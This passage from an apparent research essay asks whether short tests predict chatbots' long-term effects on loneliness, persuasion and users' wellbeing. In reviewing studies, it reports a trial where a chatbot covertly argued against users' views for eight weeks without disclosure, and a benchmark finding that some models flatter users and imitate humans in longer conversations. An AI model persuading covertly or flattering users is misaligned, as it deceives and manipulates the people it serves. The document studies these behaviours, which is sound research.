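If b is positive, among people who were equally lonely in January, those who used chatbots more were lonelier in May. Researchers can fit a second equation that predicts chatbot use in May from loneliness in January. With several surveys, they can also compare each person's loneliness and chatbot use with that person's usual levels. If Marta has always been lonelier and keener on chatbots than most people, that constant difference no longer affects the result.

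Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, with different results. The first measure was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. More chatbot use predicted more isolation four months later, and more isolation predicted more chatbot use. The second was a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected used chatbots more later on, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence is therefore stronger that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk told 404 Media that the effects on isolation were small in both directions and cautioned against calling them a spiral.

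Repeated surveys can't rule out a third factor that affects chatbot use first and loneliness later. Suppose Marta and her sister drift apart over the winter. Marta starts talking to a chatbot in January, and by May she misses her sister. The estrangement could have caused both, even though the chatbot use came before the loneliness. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as moving house or a breakup, which removes some of these cases, but a list of events would not include a gradual estrangement.

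Imprecise answers can also reintroduce reverse causation. Marta may be lonelier in January than her answer to a single question shows, and that loneliness may already have led her to the chatbot. Her chatbot use then partly reflects loneliness that her answer missed, so it will help to predict her loneliness in May even if it has no effect on her. This problem is usually worse for a single question than for a scale that averages several, which could explain why Folk and Dunn found a link with only one of their measures. Alternatively, the broader measure, which they describe as more stable, may change too slowly to show an effect within four months.

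### Does duration explain the disagreement?

| Study | Span | Design | Comparison | Measure | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Randomised trials | Person, YouTube, nothing or less caring chatbots | Short UCLA scale, straight after | Relief similar to talking to a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Randomised trial | Daily questions only | Short UCLA scale, before and after each chat | Relief after each chat, with little sign of a build-up |
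| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Randomised trial | Fellow student or journal | UCLA scale, on day 15 | No better than a journal, worse than a fellow student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Randomised trial | Word games | Full UCLA scale, four times | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Random assignment to versions, free choice of extra time | Other versions of ChatGPT | Eight-item UCLA scale | No significant effect of version in the revised paper; heavy users lonelier |
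| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Randomised trial | Usual habits | Short UCLA scale and a single rating | Lonelier |
| Folk and Dunn | 1 year | Four surveys | People who used chatbots less | Single question and a broader scale | More use predicted more loneliness on the single question only |

The results seem to get worse as the studies get longer, from relief to no effect to harm. But none of the studies followed the same people from relief into harm, and they differ in much more than length.

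How soon after a chat researchers ask about loneliness explains much of the pattern. De Freitas and colleagues found relief when they asked within minutes. But their participants' scores before the next day's chat looked much like those in the later studies, with no clear advantage over the control group. By asking at a different time, a researcher could therefore have discovered within a few days that the relief fades.

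Guingrich and Graziano's null result may not conflict with the harm that Fréget and colleagues found, because a trial with 155 people would usually miss an effect that a trial with thousands can detect.

Whether a trial finds a chatbot harmful can depend on the comparison group. Suppose that over a month loneliness falls by one point among people who carry on as usual, but doesn't change among people who have to write about their feelings every day, whether to a chatbot or in a journal. A trial that compared the chatbot with a journal would find it harmless, while a trial that compared it with ordinary life would find that it left people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

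The studies also used different chatbots. In De Freitas and colleagues' study, the caring companion reduced loneliness about four times as much as the formal assistant, although both ran on the same model. Fréget and colleagues let participants choose their own tool, and general assistants such as ChatGPT may have comforted them less than Jessie would have. Design can't fully explain the different results, though, because Sam was also a caring companion and did no better than a journal.

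The studies also differed in who took part and why they used a chatbot. In the trials, participants talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked and usually paid them to, and 71.5% of those in Fang and colleagues' trial had never used a companion chatbot. In Folk and Dunn's surveys, people had sought out chatbots themselves. Someone who wants a chatbot's company may get more out of it than a paid participant, or may be more likely to let it replace other people. Researchers can't tell which from a trial that assigns chatbots to people with little interest in them.

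Duration could still matter if talking to a chatbot replaces time with other people. Folk told 404 Media that the possible harm is a trade-off in which people talk to an AI instead of a person who would have been more rewarding. One missed dinner would hardly affect Marta's loneliness, but after a year of them her friends might have stopped inviting her. The extra dinners alone in the French experiment are consistent with an early stage of this process. But none of these randomised trials lasted longer than four weeks, so the only evidence about what happens over a year comes from people who chose how much to use a chatbot.

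## When a short test predicts the long run

The loneliness studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of duration. A political persuasion trial comes closer because it included both eight weeks of exposure and a single conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was doing so. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

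Eight weeks of covert argument shifted people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

### Do small influences add up?

This result counts against assuming that the effects of covert remarks simply add up. If they did, and each remark had a twentieth of the effect of the open conversation, or 0.018 standard deviations, twenty remarks would match the open conversation. Over eight weeks, Velez and colleagues measured an effect equivalent to that of about two remarks.

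However, the total depends on how much each attempt moved the user, how much of that movement lasted, and how often the chatbot argued its case. It could argue only when the policy came up, which may have been rare. The trial is therefore better evidence about covert persuasion in ordinary use than about the effect of reading twenty covert arguments. It also had no group that received eight weeks of open persuasion, so it can't show whether the effects of repeated open conversations would add up.

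The covert chatbot also had a harder job than Marta's, because it argued against views people already held, while Marta's agrees with her about a quarrel she brings up herself. And we can learn little about loneliness or dependence from a trial of opinions on one policy.

The estimate of 0.034 is imprecise. With three equal groups, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, so the true effect could be zero or about three times the estimate. Even the larger figure would be less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

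The same figures show that short tests can need far fewer people. Researchers need about 120 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, but about 13,600 for an effect of 0.034.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The 21 points may still be a good estimate for people who do have one, but we can't assume that everybody will.

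### How long the effect of one conversation lasts

Most short tests measure an effect right after it occurs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after GPT-4o had tried to change people's opinions on British political issues. If the 21-point shift faded to the same extent, about 8 points would be left after a month, still far more than eight weeks of covert argument achieved.

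A short test can rank chatbots correctly even if their effects fade. If one chatbot moves opinion by 20 points and another by 10, and 40% of each effect lasts, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4 but the order stays the same. An evaluator who knows how much of an effect usually lasts can correct for the fading.

The correction would be wrong for any effects that grow. Becker (2026) had 53 people rate moral scenarios, then discuss four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a control chatbot. The persuading chatbot moved their judgements in the intended direction, whether it argued for stricter standards or more leniency, and the effect grew during a two-week follow-up. The immediate measurement showed the direction correctly but understated the later effect. The sample was small, so the growth needs replication before anyone bases a correction on it.

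### From the first reply to the fifth

Predicting what a chatbot will write later should be easier than predicting what will happen to its user. In *EUDAIMONIA*'s simulated conversations, a violation in the first reply predicted later violations, though only over three more exchanges.

A revised version of the benchmark uses 229 real conversations of two to five exchanges, selected because ChatGPT's first reply broke none of the rules being checked but a later reply did. Among other things, the rules forbid flattering the user, inventing personal experiences and failing to correct a user who seems to think the chatbot is a person. Sixteen models then answered each user message in these conversations.

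Fifteen of the models had also taken the test of opening replies. Their rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.73, so roughly three-quarters of the pairs of models came out in the same order on both. Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate on both tests, and GPT-6 Astra had the second lowest. This is good support for short tests, especially since the designers had chosen conversations in which the trouble started late.

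But the exceptions would have mattered to someone choosing a model. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked 5th and 6th on opening replies but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often there.

All fifteen models broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of opening replies. This doesn't show that their behaviour got worse, because a model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule, so longer conversations gave it more chances to fail. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of checks on opening replies and 20.1% in the longer conversations, but even two replies with independent 13.8% chances of failing would give a failure rate of 26%.

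Five exchanges are still very few. Each model also received the real conversation so far, including ChatGPT's replies, so the model's own habits could not build up. *EUDAIMONIA* leaves out requirements that are impossible to judge from a single reply, such as helping users limit their time on a product.

### Thin slices of behaviour

Psychologists have studied a similar question about people, using short excerpts of behaviour that they call thin slices. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results in which observers had seen less than five minutes of someone's behaviour. The observers' predictions had an average correlation of 0.39 with outcomes in social and clinical psychology. With that correlation, if we picked two people at random, the one predicted to do better would do better about 63% of the time.

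Predictions based on less than half a minute of observation did not differ significantly in accuracy from those based on four or five minutes.

The same researchers found a stronger link in a study of college teachers. Ambady and Rosenthal's *Half a Minute* compared strangers' impressions of the teachers, formed from very brief observations, with students' ratings of them. Lumen Learning's textbook page *Initial Impression Formation* reproduces the correlations. The strangers' overall impression correlated 0.76 with the students' ratings. The correlations were higher for impressions of confidence (0.82) and optimism (0.84), but lower and not significant for empathy (0.45) and honesty (0.32).

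The significance levels imply that there were only 13 teachers, so the true overall correlation could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.92. The study also used the students' opinion of the teacher as its outcome, so it doesn't show whether a glimpse can predict how much the students learned.

A longer slice adds little if someone behaves in much the same way throughout. Suppose each half-minute slice predicts an outcome with a correlation of 0.39, and r is the correlation between two slices of the same person. Averaging k slices multiplies the predictive correlation by

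√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

Five minutes contain ten slices. If r is 0.8, watching all ten raises the correlation from 0.39 to 0.43. If r is 0.2, it rises to 0.74. Excerpt length therefore matters little for a steady trait but a great deal for behaviour that varies from moment to moment. ChatGPT's agreement with Allan Brooks was so steady that nearly any excerpt would have shown it.

The 1992 comparison has a weakness, because it compared different studies, and researchers may have used longer observations for outcomes that were harder to predict. *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, a review of later research, describes a more direct test. In its hypothetical example, judges count how often people smile in one minute of a conversation and in the full fifteen minutes, and researchers check whether both counts predict equally well how nervous those people say they are. According to *How Long?*,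 thin slices are reliable and valid for some behaviours, but it is less clear whether scoring methods such as counting, timing and rating a behaviour are comparable.

Thin slices are a better analogy for judging a chatbot's manner than for judging its effects. An excerpt shows something of how a chatbot behaves, just as a glimpse of a teacher shows something of how the teacher behaves, but it isn't evidence about how lonely Marta will be in two months.

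### When an early measure can replace a late one

A correlation between a surrogate measure and the late outcome isn't enough to justify using one in place of the other. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition for clinical trials in 1989. For chatbots, let Z be the chatbot someone uses, S the early measure and Y the late outcome. The condition is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

In other words, once we know someone's early result, knowing which chatbot they used doesn't help us predict their late outcome. Any difference the chatbots make to the late outcome must appear in the early measure.

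Suppose the early measure is whether users are willing, after one session, to call an estranged relative, and the late outcome is whether they have reconciled two months later. The table compares chatbot B with two possible versions of chatbot A.

| | Willing after one session | Reconciled, if willing | Reconciled, if unwilling | Reconciled overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot B | 40% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
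| Chatbot A, condition holds | 60% | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Chatbot A, condition fails | 60% | 45% | 10% | 31% |

When the condition holds, A's early lead of 20 points becomes a late lead of 20 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 10 points. An evaluator who knew the 70% and 20% from earlier research could have calculated the late lead after the first session.

When the condition fails, A has the same early lead but finishes nine points behind. Perhaps users keep talking to A and it revives the grievance in later sessions. With either chatbot, willing users are still much more likely to reconcile than unwilling ones. The early measure therefore predicts the late outcome within each group, but anyone who used it to choose between the chatbots would choose the wrong one.

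Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial is a milder, real example. If two people gave the same engagement rating on the first day, but one had a relationship-seeking chatbot and the other a relationship-avoiding one, the trial's average trends would put their ratings about seven points apart on the last day. The first-day rating therefore fails Prentice's condition. But the chatbot that was rated higher on the first day was also rated higher on the last, so a flawed surrogate can still lead to the right choice.

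The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors extended the approach with a surrogate index, which combines several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. An evaluator might combine willingness to call with mood and plans to see friends, to try to capture more of the ways a chatbot affects people. The link between early and late results must also be the same for the people in the new test as for those in the earlier research. It may differ, for example, between users of a 2024 chatbot and users of its successor.

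The condition is more plausible when people stop using the chatbot before the early measurement, because it can't influence them further. If someone returns every evening, each conversation could influence them again.

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

A surrogate can fail even when the outcome is measured almost immediately afterwards. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to British adults for an average of seven minutes about one of eight real petitions. They then measured people's attitudes to the petition and recorded who signed it. Compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

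Most research on AI persuasion measures only attitudes, so it matters whether the chatbot that changes the most minds also collects the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on attitudes had a correlation of 0.05 with the effect on signing. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was significant. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for collecting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

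Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already supported it, which may explain why the two measures differed.

With 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so attitudes may be a somewhat better guide than these figures suggest. They were also a correct guide to the simpler question of whether the chatbots were persuasive at all, but they were of little use for choosing between chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the problem by counting signatures, which didn't require a longer study.

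### A good session and the next one

The strongest evidence against relying on one session comes from a study of users' enjoyment. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 university students through ten daily conversations with InteLLA, a voice agent that remembers earlier sessions. Each lasted about five minutes, and the students then rated its quality (how natural and pleasant it was) and how much they had enjoyed it on 7-point scales. They also rated how familiar the agent felt, how well it seemed to remember them and how comfortable they were discussing personal matters.

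Quality had the strongest link with enjoyment of the same session. One extra point for quality went with 0.43 points more enjoyment when the other ratings were equal. To find out what carried over, the researchers fitted equations of this form:

next session's rating = personal constant + b × a different rating from this session + c × the same rating from this session + time trend + error

The personal constant removes lasting differences between students. For quality, b was not significant for any of the later ratings, including enjoyment.

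Feeling remembered, by contrast, had no significant direct link with enjoyment on the day, but each extra point went with 0.165 points more comfort in discussing personal matters at the next session. Each point of comfort went with 0.497 points more enjoyment of that session. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about 0.08 points. An evaluator who tested InteLLA for only a day would have missed this indirect link. One student said that after InteLLA forgot their cat's name, they began to treat the conversations as speaking practice instead of trying to build a relationship.

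A link of 0.08 points on a 7-point scale is tiny, and with only 24 students, the researchers could easily have missed a modest carry-over from quality. The study also doesn't establish that a better memory would help, because students felt better remembered after sessions they had enjoyed, so the feeling partly reflects how much they already liked the agent. In Kirk and colleagues' far larger trial, giving a chatbot memory had no significant effect on how engaging people found it.

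The missing carry-over also matters less when a developer uses a short test to choose between two chatbots. All the students used the same agent, so the equations show only whether an unusually good conversation on Monday improves Tuesday's. Even if it doesn't, the chatbot that is better on Monday may well still be better on Tuesday, because the same chatbot produces both conversations.

### Which faults a short test can catch

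Short tests will probably catch faults that a chatbot shows often and from the start, such as flattery or pretending to be human. They can also catch a rare fault that is harmful in itself, such as an invented drug dose, if evaluators choose prompts likely to provoke it.

A short experiment with people can detect harm that a single conversation can cause, if researchers measure the harm itself instead of asking users to rate the chatbot.

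Testing for faults that depend on earlier conversation requires a long transcript, but not necessarily a long study, because a developer can replay hundreds of old messages and read the chatbot's next reply the same afternoon.

Short tests are least reliable for changes that build up between sessions, such as wanting a chatbot more while liking it less, or seeing less of one's friends. Researchers could look for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later result, by randomly assigning people to several chatbots for some months and measuring them after the first session and again at the end. If the first measurements accounted for the final differences between the chatbots, developers could use them to test similar chatbots in a day. They would still have to repeat the long trial occasionally, because a new model may affect people in ways the early measurements don't capture.
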